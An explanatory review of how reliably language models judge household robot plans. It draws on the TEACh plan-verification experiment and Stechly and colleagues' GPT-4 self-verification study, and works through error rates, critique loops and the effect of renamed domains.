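# Reliability of language models as judges of robot plans: bias, knowledge cutoffs and hallucination

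## How a language model is used to judge a robot's plan

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Robotics researchers use these models as planners, which turn an instruction like "make coffee" into a list of actions for a robot to carry out. These lists often contain mistakes, as do the recordings of human behaviour from which robots learn. Some researchers therefore prompt a language model, which may be the same one that wrote the plan, to find the faulty steps. The model that checks the plan is the judge, and the model or program that writes and revises it is the planner.

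### A plan, its state and its faults

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated body that acts on objects in a physical or simulated space. Planning for it means finding a sequence of actions that changes a room from its current state to one that meets a goal. For example, the goal might be a clean mug full of coffee on the dining table. At the start, the agent's only hand is empty, the mug is clean and empty on the counter, and the coffee machine is off. Not counting walking, the agent can reach the goal in five actions.

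| Step | What must hold before it | What holds after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. PickUp(Mug) | Hand empty, mug within reach | Hand holds the clean, empty mug |
| 2. Place(CoffeeMachine) | Hand holds a mug | Mug in the machine, hand empty |
| 3. ToggleOn(CoffeeMachine) | Machine off | Machine on, mug full of coffee |
| 4. PickUp(Mug) | Hand empty, mug within reach | Hand holds the full mug |
| 5. Place(DiningTable) | Hand holds an object the table can take | Full mug on the table, hand empty |

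The middle column lists preconditions, the facts that must hold for an action to go ahead. The right-hand column tracks effects, the changes that actions cause, from step to step.

Actions of this kind come from *TEACh*, a collection of household sessions for which Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) paired people online. One person in each pair knew the task, and the other steered a simulated body through it. The TEACh coffee task ends a little earlier than the example, as soon as the room contains a clean mug filled with coffee. TEACh runs on the simulator described in *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017), and the table follows that simulator's rules in simplified form. "Within reach", for instance, means by default in view, unobstructed and no more than 1.5 metres away. The Allen Institute for AI's *interactive physics* guide requires an empty hand for picking up an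 object and a suitable receptacle for putting it down. A coffee machine accepts only mugs, according to the institute's list of the simulator's object types, and an empty mug fills with coffee if it is in a machine that is on.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes redundant, contradictory and missing actions. A redundant action is a needless repetition or part of a pair that cancels out. For example, an agent that first picks up a spoon and puts it back still delivers the coffee, but takes two extra actions. A contradictory action works against an earlier action or the goal, as Pour(Sink) would between steps 4 and 5. A missing action is one that the goal requires but the plan lacks.

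Some omissions are much easier to find than others. If the plan leaves out step 1, the agent is at the coffee machine with nothing in its hand, and Place fails. If it leaves out step 3, the four remaining actions all succeed, but the mug that arrives on the table is empty. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models that plan, separately scores whether a plan can run and whether it reaches the goal when it runs.

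The result of a plan depends on the starting state as well as the actions. If the mug on the counter is dirty, the same five steps still run, but they produce coffee in a dirty mug. Under the simulator's rules, running water cleans the mug but also fills it if it is empty, and the machine pours coffee only into an empty mug. The repaired plan therefore needs a trip to the sink and then a Pour action to empty the mug, and neither need is apparent from the original five actions.

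### What a formal verifier does and what a judge does

Planning researchers commonly write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An engineer specifies the available actions with their preconditions and effects, the facts true at the start, and the goal. The starting state is s₀, and M(s, a) is the state that results when the agent performs action a in state s. A plan a₁, …, a_T produces the states s_t = M(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is valid if the preconditions of every action a_t hold in s_{t−1} and the goal holds in the final state s_T.

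A sound verifier is a program that approves only plans valid under its formal model of the world. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, use one called VAL. It goes through the actions in order and updates the state after each one. If a precondition fails, it reports the action and the missing fact. For the coffee plan without its first step, VAL would report that Place(CoffeeMachine) requires a held object and the hand is empty.

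*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025), which presents a framework for diagnosing the physical safety of language models that make decisions for embodied agents, divides this kind of check into stages. The first stage looks up every action and object name. The second tests whether the objects are the right type for the action, which ToggleOn(Mug) would fail. The third compares preconditions with the current state, and can also distinguish steps in the wrong order from a missing step. For example, if steps 1 and 2 are swapped, the precondition of Place becomes true one step too late.

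Soundness guarantees only that an approved plan is valid in the formal model, which may differ from the real kitchen. If the engineer left cleanliness out of the model, VAL would approve the plan with the dirty mug. A valid plan can also contain unnecessary steps, such as the detour with the spoon, which breaks no precondition and leaves the goal intact.

A language-model judge works without any such model. Hariharan and colleagues give the judge the goal and the list of actions as plain text, and ask it to comment on what each action does and whether the goal needs it. The judge marks an unnecessary or contradictory step with the tag #REMOVE and gives a reason. If the plan lacks something, it adds #MISSING and a description. The planner, also a language model, applies these criticisms, and the two alternate until the judge has no further objections or five rounds have passed. The judge has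 no access to images or a simulator. This is zero-shot verification, because the prompt contains no worked examples and the judge was not trained for the task.

VAL computes the state after each action, so its verdict on step 4 depends on what steps 1 to 3 did. A language model judge may say where the mug is on every line of its commentary, but nothing in the procedure ensures that those lines match the true state or each other. However, the judge can use everyday knowledge that no engineer wrote down. In the example, the coffee machine is still on when the plan ends. VAL would not report an error, since the goal does not mention the machine. A language model might well flag a missing ToggleOff, and whether that is a real error or a false alarm depends on what the person who set the goal intended.

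### Before, during and after the run

Researchers use judges at different moments, and the moment decides how much information a judge has.

Before execution, the judge has only the goal and the proposed list of actions, sometimes with a description of the scene. For everything else, it must rely on what kitchens are usually like. The judge used by Hariharan and colleagues has the same limited information, although its action sequences come from recorded TEACh sessions rather than from a robot about to move. At this stage, a judge can catch only planning failures, where the plan itself is wrong. Execution failures, such as the gripper dropping a mug despite a sound plan, have not happened yet.

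A monitor that runs during execution also has the actions so far and their results. This can give it grounding, which means that sensors, a simulator or a state record tie its verdict to the actual scene. The simulator AI2-THOR, for example, returns an image and a record of its objects after every action. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *environment state* documentation, the record for each object includes its distance, its visibility, whether the agent has picked it up and which receptacles hold it. A physical robot has to estimate such facts from its sensors.

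In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a system around this kind of feedback and tried it in a simulator and on a four-legged robot with one arm. A program tests the preconditions of each proposed skill against the current state. If one fails, the program passes a plain sentence such as "I am not holding cereal" to the language model, which proposes a corrective step. Fault detection therefore depends on preconditions that people defined in advance, not on the language model. Raman and colleagues also assume that every skill works perfectly once its preconditions hold, so the system is not designed to handle the dropped mug.

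*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses language models that take in images as well as text to assess an agent's run while it is in progress. Their feedback can prompt the agent to backtrack. Most of the agents operate websites and desktop software, so the evidence applies to robots only indirectly, but one is a simulated robot that has to assemble a small stand and hang a tool on it.

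After the run, a judge uses the trajectory, the full record of states and actions, to decide whether the task succeeded. For software agents, Andrade and colleagues give the judge the task and a sequence of screenshots, each paired with the action taken. A scripted check in a simulator is easier because it can read the internal state. TEACh's program, for example, looks for a clean mug with coffee in it. A verdict at this stage comes too late to help that run, but it can settle a benchmark score, decide which runs become training data, or go into the written lessons that an agent receives before its next attempt. A verdict of "failed" alone doesn't show whether the plan or the arm was to blame.

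### Counting a judge's errors

False acceptance means that the judge passes something faulty, and false rejection means that it flags something correct as faulty. Both terms need a unit, which can be a step, a plan or an outcome. If a plan contains three faulty steps and the judge flags two of them, it has falsely accepted one step but not the plan. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items that it flags.

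Papers report false acceptances and false rejections under other names, and they differ on what "positive" means. Hariharan and colleagues count a faulty step as a positive, so their false positives are false rejections. Stechly and colleagues count a plan that the model calls valid as a positive, so their false positives are false acceptances. The same is true for Andrade and colleagues, who count a successful run as a positive.

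| Source | Unit | Published measure | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | Step | Recall on faulty steps | 1 − recall = false acceptance rate |
| Hariharan and colleagues | Step | Precision on faulty steps | 1 − precision = share of flags that were wrong (not a false rejection rate) |
| Stechly and colleagues | Plan | False positive rate | False acceptance rate |
| Stechly and colleagues | Plan | False negative rate | False rejection rate |
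| Andrade and colleagues | Outcome of a trajectory | True positive rate | 1 − true positive rate = false rejection rate |
| Andrade and colleagues | Outcome of a trajectory | True negative rate | 1 − true negative rate = false acceptance rate |

Precision does not convert directly into a false rejection rate, which also depends on recall and on the ratio of faulty to correct steps. For example, if a judge checks 100 steps, 20 of them faulty, and raises 20 flags, 16 of them right, its recall and precision are both 80%. It falsely accepts 4 of the 20 faulty steps, a rate of 20%. Its 4 wrong flags fall on the 80 correct steps, so its false rejection rate is 5%. In general, with recall r, precision p, F faulty steps and S correct ones, the false rejection rate is r × (1 − p)/p × F/S. Missing steps complicate the count further, because an omitted step is not on the list being judged and a mistaken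 #MISSING tag does not fault any particular step.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can also mislead. If an agent succeeds in a share SR of its runs, accuracy equals SR times the judge's true positive rate plus (1 − SR) times its true negative rate. A judge that approved every run would have an accuracy of SR, so it would look better the more capable the agent was.

Even after conversion, figures from different rows are not directly comparable, because the papers define faults differently. Hariharan and colleagues count the spoon detour as an error. VAL would accept it, and it would not affect a score based only on whether the coffee reached the table.

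### Sources of distortion, and what a wrong verdict costs

Hariharan and colleagues say that bias, knowledge cutoffs and hallucination may limit their zero-shot method, but they do not measure the effect of each. A bias is a systematic tendency in a judge's verdicts, for instance toward approval. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, so the judge may lack facts about anything newer. A hallucination is a statement by the model that is unsupported by its input or by the facts, such as saying that the agent is holding the mug when no earlier step picks it up.

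A reader can ignore a wrong verdict in a chat window, but a robot that acts on one changes the room around it. Some changes are permanent even in simulation. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *object state changes* guide, a cooked, sliced or broken object can be restored only by resetting the scene, which is impossible in a real kitchen. In the simulator, an action also fails if its preconditions do not hold, so a running microwave stays shut, whereas a physical arm may pull at the door anyway. Kolve and colleagues give possible damage to the surroundings or the robot as one reason for training in simulation.

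False rejections can also do harm. Suppose the judge tags the first PickUp(Mug) as redundant because the same action appears again at step 4. If the planner then deletes it, a plan that would have worked fails at its first action.

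## What the experiment on household plans measured

Hariharan and colleagues ran what is probably the most direct test of how often a prompted judge misjudges household steps. They took 100 episodes from TEACh, covering 15 household goals and 1,408 human-generated actions, and marked the faulty actions by hand. They had four language models check the same actions from the text alone: OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout. They also paired each model as planner with every model as judge, for 16 pairings, in a loop of up to five rounds.

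### The episodes and the hand labels

TEACh sessions are much longer than the lists of actions that the judges received. Padmakumar and colleagues collected 4,365 sessions and released 3,047 successful ones, covering 12 types of task from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. The person steering the simulated body took about 132 actions per session on average, with about 55 for coffee and 295 for breakfast. The episodes in the judge experiment average only 14 actions. Hariharan and colleagues call them a curated slice of TEACh and do not explain how they chose or shortened them. Many TEACh actions are single steps and turns, so dropping most of the walking could account for the difference. One kind of fault that the judges missed involved an object that the agent picks up early and uses only much later, and a list of 14 actions has little room for such gaps.

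The missing actions in the sample are also odd. Every released TEACh session ended in a state that passed the simulator's success check, so none can lack anything its task required. Yet the judges caught a session in which the bread was sliced but no sandwich was assembled. That could happen if an episode covers only part of a session, or if the goal written above the list requires more than the original task did. The second explanation is plausible because the planner's prompt instructs a language model to work out the goal from the actions and some context. But elsewhere Hariharan and colleagues refer to the goal set by the Commander, the person in each TEACh pair who knew the task. If a model guessed the goal wrong, correct steps would look faulty because of an error made before the judging began.

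The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that whether a step is necessary is partly a matter of opinion, but it does not state how many people labelled the actions or how often they agreed. Agreement on household material can be low. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two annotators judged whether each of 100 action sequences from ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, kept to the plan that the agent had declared. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.19 to 0.42 depending on which model had produced the sequences. These values do not carry over to judgments of whether a step is needed, but they are a good reason to use a second annotator and publish an agreement figure.

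It is also unclear whether the labels were made before the judges ran. Hariharan and colleagues say their results come from manual annotations of the planner's final output. An annotator who has just read a fluent reason for deleting a step may well agree with it, which would raise both recall and precision.

TEACh sessions can be replayed in the simulator, so the researchers could have deleted the flagged actions, replayed the rest and checked whether the task still succeeded. That test would not have depended on anyone's opinion. The paper describes plan success rates and reductions in plan length as "reported separately" but gives neither. It also gives no measurements for two claims in its abstract, that the loop improves the spatial organisation of the actions and that it preserves the places where people recovered from their own mistakes. The second claim especially needs evidence because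 the judge's instructions conflict with it. Picking up the wrong object and putting it back is a recovery, but under those instructions the judge should mark both actions for removal because they cancel out.

### Scores from a single pass

Recall is the share of faulty steps that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The last column of the table converts recall into the false acceptance rate for steps.

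| Judge | Recall | Precision | Faulty steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 26% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% | 78% |

All four models did far better than the rule-based program. But Hariharan and colleagues do not list its rules, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a careful set of rules could do.

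The abstract reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no single judge reached both. The o4-mini judge reached 90% recall after several rounds with DeepSeek-R1 as planner, but its precision there was 80%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision as a judge but never flagged more than 68% of the faults.

The paper does not report how many of the 1,408 actions were faulty, so the false rejection rate cannot be calculated. o4-mini's single-pass scores would mean that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the correct actions if a fifth of all actions were faulty, and 6% if half were.

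The same omission makes it hard to know how far to trust DeepSeek-R1's perfect precision. If a share q of a judge's flags is wrong in the long run, the probability that n independent flags are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A judge with 50 correct flags out of 50 could therefore have a true error rate of almost 6%, and a judge with 200 out of 200 could have one of 1.5%.

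If a fifth of the 1,408 actions were faulty, a recall of 68% means about 192 flags and a bound of 1.6%. If only one action in twenty was faulty, there were about 48 flags and the bound is 6%. The true bound is probably looser in either case, because the flags come from 100 episodes that share 15 goals and so are not independent. Rounding also loosens it slightly, since with over 200 flags, precision would still round to 100% if one flag were wrong.

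Hariharan and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for any of their scores. Some later work includes them. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which evaluates judges of software agents, reports a recall of 1.00 for several judges on runs where the agent used the wrong tool, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.00. An interval that wide corresponds to roughly 50 runs.

### What further rounds added

The next table gives recall and precision for the loop, with judges in the rows and planners in the columns.

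| Judge | Planner: o4-mini | Planner: DeepSeek-R1 | Planner: Gemini 2.5 | Planner: LLaMA 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% / 90% | 90% / 80% | 85% / 91% | 89% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% / 99% | 68% / 100% | 62% / 100% | 66% / 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84% / 98% | 86% / 97% | 89% / 99% | 89% / 96% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 76% / 92% | 81% / 90% | 79% / 93% | 75% / 89% |

Hariharan and colleagues report that iteration raises recall by 5–10% on average across all combinations, and conclude that it does so "without sacrificing precision". The average gain over the 16 pairings of planner and judge is 5.5 percentage points, but gains varied widely by judge. Gemini 2.5 gained 13 points on average, o4-mini 8 and LLaMA 4 Scout about 4. DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing when judging its own plans and lost between 2 and 6 points when judging those of the other planners.

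The claim about precision does not hold for o4-mini, whose precision dropped from 93% to between 80% and 91%. With DeepSeek-R1 as planner, o4-mini caught 80 of every 100 faulty steps in a single pass and raised about 6 wrong flags. In the loop, it caught 90 and raised about 22. The 10 extra catches came with about 16 extra wrong flags, each of which could remove a step that the robot needs. Gemini 2.5 improved on both measures. When it judged its own plans, its catches rose from 74 to 89 per 100 faulty steps and its wrong flags fell from about 8 to 1.

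That fall in wrong flags is an improvement for Gemini 2.5, but it is unclear how the researchers calculated the scores. The first round of the loop should be the same as the single pass, because the planner has not edited anything yet. If the researchers had added up the flags from every round, neither recall nor the number of wrong flags could have gone down. Perhaps they scored only the final plan, or ran the first round again and got different answers, or had the planner restate the goal. If the cause was ordinary variation between runs, DeepSeek-R1's drop of 6 points suggests that many of the reported gains are no larger than the noise.

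Hariharan and colleagues also write that models generally perform best when paired with themselves. This is true of three of the four judges by F-score, which combines recall and precision. The fourth, LLaMA 4 Scout, had its lowest recall and precision when it was also the planner. The pattern is weak evidence about self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, because the loop starts from sequences that people recorded.

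### Why a loop that stops may not have finished

Hariharan and colleagues report on their conference poster that the judge had no further objections to 62% of sequences after one round, 89% after two, 96.5% after three, 98.5% after four and 99.7% after five. They describe the 96.5% as plans "fixed" within three rounds.

The curve counts a sequence as converged once the judge flags nothing more. A judge that approved everything would therefore make every sequence converge in the first round without catching a single fault. DeepSeek-R1 shows the same problem to a lesser degree. It let about a third of the faulty steps through, yet each sequence still counted as converged once it stopped flagging steps. If a model consistently misses one type of fault, such as objects picked up long before use, another round with the same model is unlikely to help. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey,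 makes the general point that self-generated critique does not by itself guarantee a match with the actual environment.

The curve must also combine results from several judges or pairings, because 100 sequences counted once each cannot produce a share of 96.5%. The paper doesn't break these results down, so readers can't tell whether a quick finish came from an accurate judge or a lenient one.

Hariharan and colleagues also support the loop with a mathematical argument. Let E(π) be the number of errors in a plan π, and let V(π) be the plan after one round of criticism and revision. They assume that V is "conservative", meaning that the expected value of E(V(π)) is never greater than E(π). If a plan has no errors, the expected number must stay at zero, so the judge must never raise a wrong flag that leads the planner to damage the plan. Three of the four judges raised wrong flags in a single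 pass, and the paper shows valid steps marked for removal, including picking up a second plate for a dinner table.

A small model shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a plan has 2 faulty and 12 correct steps. In each round the judge catches 80% of the faults present and wrongly flags 5% of the correct steps, and every wrong flag leads to one new fault. The rates are invented for illustration. A round then leaves a fifth of the existing faults in place and adds 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 new ones. Leaving aside the small changes in plan length and the rule for stopping, the expected number of faults runs:

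2 → 1.0 → 0.8 → 0.76 → … → 0.75

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, and later rounds add about as many faults as they remove. A plan that began with 12 correct steps and no faults would have 0.6 faults on average after one round. In this model, the assumption holds for plans with many faults but fails for nearly clean ones, which the loop is supposed to produce.

Hariharan and colleagues conclude that each round cuts the expected number of errors by at least a fixed fraction δ, but this does not follow from their assumption. A judge that never flags anything satisfies the assumption and leaves the number of errors unchanged. Their conclusion would also mean that the expected number of errors shrinks towards zero over repeated rounds, and the recall figures give no sign of this.

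### From single actions to whole plans

A robot carries out whole plans, so the scores for single actions need to be converted into scores for whole plans. If a judge catches each fault with probability r, independently of the others, it catches all k faults in a plan with probability rᵏ.

| Faults in the plan | Recall 90% | Recall 80% | Recall 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
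| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

When a plan has five faults, the model with the best recall in the experiment would miss at least one of them in about 40% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, with 68% recall, would miss at least one in 85%.

The assumption that misses are independent is probably wrong. A judge that overlooks one early pickup is likely to overlook the next one too, so misses would cluster in certain plans, and the judge would catch every fault in more of the others. At 90% recall, the probability of catching all five faults is between 0.5, if no two misses fall in the same plan, and 0.9, if the judge catches either all or none of the faults in each plan. At 68% recall, the range is 0 to 0.68. The number of faults per episode would narrow these ranges, but the paper does not include it.

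A judge that serves only as an alarm does much better by this calculation. It needs to flag only one fault to stop a bad plan, so it accepts the plan only if it misses every fault. With five independent faults and a recall of 68%, the probability of missing them all is 0.32⁵, or about 0.3%. That probability rises to 32% when the plan has a single fault, so an alarm works worst on plans that are almost right.

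A judge can also make the opposite error of objecting to a correct plan, and this becomes more likely as plans get longer. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, again independently, it objects to 13% of correct plans with 14 steps and 73% of those with 132 steps, the average length of a TEACh session. The 1% is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why precision on short lists of steps is a poor guide to how a judge would perform on full sessions.

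### What remained a conjecture, and what came later

Hariharan and colleagues' remark about "inherent biases, knowledge cutoff dates, and potential hallucinations" remained a conjecture, because the recall score counts a missed fault the same way whatever caused it. To test for bias, the researchers could have changed something irrelevant about a plan, such as its author's name, and compared the verdicts. To test for hallucination, they could have replayed each session and counted the statements in the judge's commentary that contradicted the simulator. The data could hardly have revealed an effect of cutoff dates, because mugs, microwaves and sandwiches were common long before any model's cutoff. TEACh had also been public since 2021, so some of the judges may have been trained on its sessions.

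All four judges date from 2025, and newer models have superseded them. No replication appears to have been published as of October 2026. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It presents a benchmark for assistive robots that watch a person with cognitive impairment do a household task. A program generated the episodes and inserted errors modelled on clinical studies, such as skipping a step or using a fork instead of a spoon. The judge receives the task's name, a description of the scene and the actions so far, all as text. After each action, it estimates the probability that an error has just occurred, and an estimate of 50% or more counts as an alarm.

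With reasoning switched on, the larger of the newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) raised their first alarm at exactly the right step in 42–50% of the faulty episodes, but they also raised an alarm in 30–77% of the correct ones. People who judged the same material raised their first alarm at the right step in 73% of the faulty episodes and raised a false alarm in 17% of the correct ones. With reasoning switched off, several models reported an error probability near zero at almost every step.

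This experiment differs from the TEACh experiment in more than its models. Wang and colleagues tested the language models on only 30 faulty and 30 correct episodes. A judge also has to respond before seeing the rest of the sequence, and gets no credit for an alarm that is one step late. Even so, the false alarms are consistent with small error rates per step adding up over long plans. The episodes have about 25 steps, of which about 18 count towards the score. If the steps were independent, a judge would need to fault only 2–8% of correct steps to raise a false alarm in 30–77% of correct episodes.

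Other researchers have moved from prompting a judge to training one. *GNNVerifier* (2026), which cites the paper by Hariharan and colleagues, trains a neural network that represents plans as graphs, using correct plans that a program has deliberately damaged. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) measured how checking affects task success, which the TEACh experiment did not measure. In their household simulators, an agent proposes several possible next actions, and a model that takes in images and text picks the best one. An off-the-shelf model brought no improvement over the agent alone. After training on synthetic failures, a verifier built on a 3-billion-parameter model raised average success from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44% to 49% on another.

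## Whether checking a plan is easier than writing one

The four judges in the TEACh experiment caught most of the faulty steps in a single pass. Researchers already had a general reason to expect a language model to be a useful judge, even of its own plans. Stechly and colleagues trace that expectation to an argument from computer science:

1. Checking a plan takes less computation than finding one.
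2. A language model does better at tasks that take less computation.
3. So a language model should be better at checking plans than at writing them.

Checking a plan takes less computation than finding one when the problem has a formal model. VAL checks a five-step plan by testing the preconditions of five actions and then the goal. A blind search for the same plan, with ten possible actions at each step, might have to try 100,000 sequences. Real planning programs search far more efficiently, but on hard problems their computation still grows much faster with plan length than VAL's does.

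Stechly and colleagues doubt the premise that a language model does better at tasks that take less computation. They think "approximate retrieval" may describe what these models do better than "reasoning" does. On that view, a model does well when a question resembles its training text, however much computation the question needs. Checking a plan could then be harder than writing one, because people publish many more sets of instructions than step-by-step audits of faulty plans.

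Comparing a model's success rate at writing plans with its accuracy at checking them does not settle the dispute over which is easier, because a random sequence of actions almost never works, while a random yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o both write and check travel plans. It wrote an acceptable plan 7.2% of the time and gave the right verdict 45.5% of the time. Its checking score was about six times its writing score, but still below the 50% expected from guessing, since the test set was balanced between good and bad plans.

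### GPT-4 as planner and judge

Stechly and colleagues tested the argument on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, so its scores are out of date, but the experiment still shows in detail how a judge can fail. GPT-4 received 100 problems in each of four domains. It wrote a solution to each problem, then checked that solution under a separate prompt. Any criticism went back to it with the history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the GPT-4 judge with a sound verifier, which for plans was VAL.

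In Blocksworld, the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks with a hand that holds one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names, such as "succumb" for an action and "pain" for one of its preconditions. The other two domains are puzzles. One involves colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour, and the other involves combining four numbers to make 24.

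| Set-up | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 judges its own solutions | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Sound verifier says only "wrong" | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| Sound verifier names the first error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| Sound verifier lists all errors | 83% | 6% | 34% | – |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier picks | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |

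Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, with a gain of 15 percentage points. With 100 problems per set-up, that is only just larger than chance variation would explain, and the fall from 4% to 0% in Mystery Blocksworld amounts to four problems. Using VAL, a sound verifier, led to much larger gains everywhere except in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rarely wrote a valid plan for VAL to approve.

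In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, the success rate was 87% when the feedback included the first error and 60% when it was only "wrong". These results do not fit their conclusion that the content of the feedback makes very little difference as long as the verifier is sound. A judge's reasons can therefore matter a great deal to a planner if they are correct.

To test GPT-4 as a judge separately, the researchers gave it five plans for each problem: a correct one, one in which a precondition fails, one that runs but misses the goal, a random one, and one GPT-4 had written.

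| Domain | False acceptance of plans | False rejection of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) |

The Blocksworld figures are not fully consistent. The paper gives an accuracy of 359 out of 500, but 88 errors would leave 412 correct verdicts. The appendix breakdown also lists 49 false acceptances instead of 64. The Mystery Blocksworld figures are consistent with each other.

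The Blocksworld average also overstates the judge's reliability, because it includes 100 random plans, all of which GPT-4 rejected. In a loop, the judge has to catch the planner's own mistakes. According to the appendix, GPT-4 approved 53 of the 55 valid plans it had written, but also 17 of the 45 invalid ones, a false acceptance rate of 38%.

A short calculation connects these rates to the loop's success. Suppose the planner writes a valid plan with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of valid plans and a share f of invalid ones. If attempts are independent, the share of accepted plans that are valid is

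pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.40, a = 53/55 and f = 17/45, the share of accepted plans that are valid is 63%, not far from the 55% that Stechly and colleagues measured. With a sound verifier, f is zero, so every accepted plan is valid and the loop fails only when it runs out of rounds. If the planner improved to p = 0.90 and the judge stayed the same, 96% of accepted plans would be valid, so a loop can become much more successful without the model getting any better at checking.

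### What changed with the names

GPT-4 approved 85% of valid plans in Blocksworld but only 3% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same domain with the names changed. VAL, an automated plan validator, would perform the same operations in both. GPT-4 still judged 398 of 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly (79.6%), but rejecting every plan would have produced 397 correct verdicts.

These rates also explain why the loop solved nothing. If 4% of plans are valid, the judge accepts about 0.6% of the plans it checks. Over 15 independent rounds, about nine in ten problems would end without an accepted plan. Stechly and colleagues describe the same pattern: the judge rejects most answers, and the loop times out on later, worse ones.

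Since the renaming left the rules and structure unchanged, GPT-4's verdicts must have depended on the words and not only on the rules in its prompt. The test does not show whether familiar names like "stack" helped the judge in Blocksworld, misleading ones like "succumb" confused it in the renamed version, or both. People would probably find the renamed rules harder too.

A judge of household plans reads familiar words such as "mug" and "microwave", so a collapse on this scale is unlikely. Errors are more likely when a familiar word has an unfamiliar rule. In AI2-THOR, for example, rinsing an empty mug also fills it, and a judge that relies on the usual meaning of "rinse" would miss this. This is an inference from block puzzles, and none of these experiments tested it on household plans.

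More recent studies have found a similar dependence when models write plans. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the predicates in Blocksworld, the terms that describe its facts, without changing the optimal plans. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model never refused to answer, so the loss came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold.

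In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten planning domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none in two unfamiliar domains. It also did much worse when names were replaced with arbitrary symbols. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about leading models. Neither study measured whether renaming harms checking as much as it harms writing.

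### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

When GPT-4 rejected a plan, it also had to explain why. For a plan that could not run, it had to name the first failing action and its unmet preconditions, and for a plan that missed the goal, the unmet parts of the goal. Stechly and colleagues compared each explanation with VAL's. Each cell in the table gives the number of plans GPT-4 rejected, the number for which it named the right kind of fault, and the number for which it identified the exact fault.

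| Faulty plans | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition fails | 70 / 63 / 8 of 100 | 100 / 100 / 24 of 100 |
| Goal missed | 98 / 12 / 12 of 100 | 98 / 12 / 12 of 100 |
| Random | 100 / 94 / 2 of 100 | 100 / 100 / 59 of 100 |
| Written by GPT-4, a precondition fails | 25 / 24 / 0 of 40 | 89 / 89 / 12 of 89 |
| Written by GPT-4, goal missed | 3 / 2 / 2 of 5 | 8 / 0 / 0 of 8 |

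In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 98 of the 100 plans that missed the goal, but for 86 of those it did not identify the kind of fault. A planner that followed such a critique would change a correct action and still miss the goal. For GPT-4's own plans with a failed precondition, none of the critiques was correct. A test that scores only whether the model accepts or rejects a plan would count all these rejections as successes.

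Oddly, the critiques were more often exact in Mystery Blocksworld. This may be because a judge that rejects nearly every plan tends to cite an early action as the error, and in a random plan an early action is often the first to fail. The paper does not test this explanation.

GPT-4 made similar errors on both puzzles. A program can check a graph colouring by looking at each connection once, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In 256 of 500 cases, its critique cited a connection that was not in the graph. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 but still marked the expression wrong.

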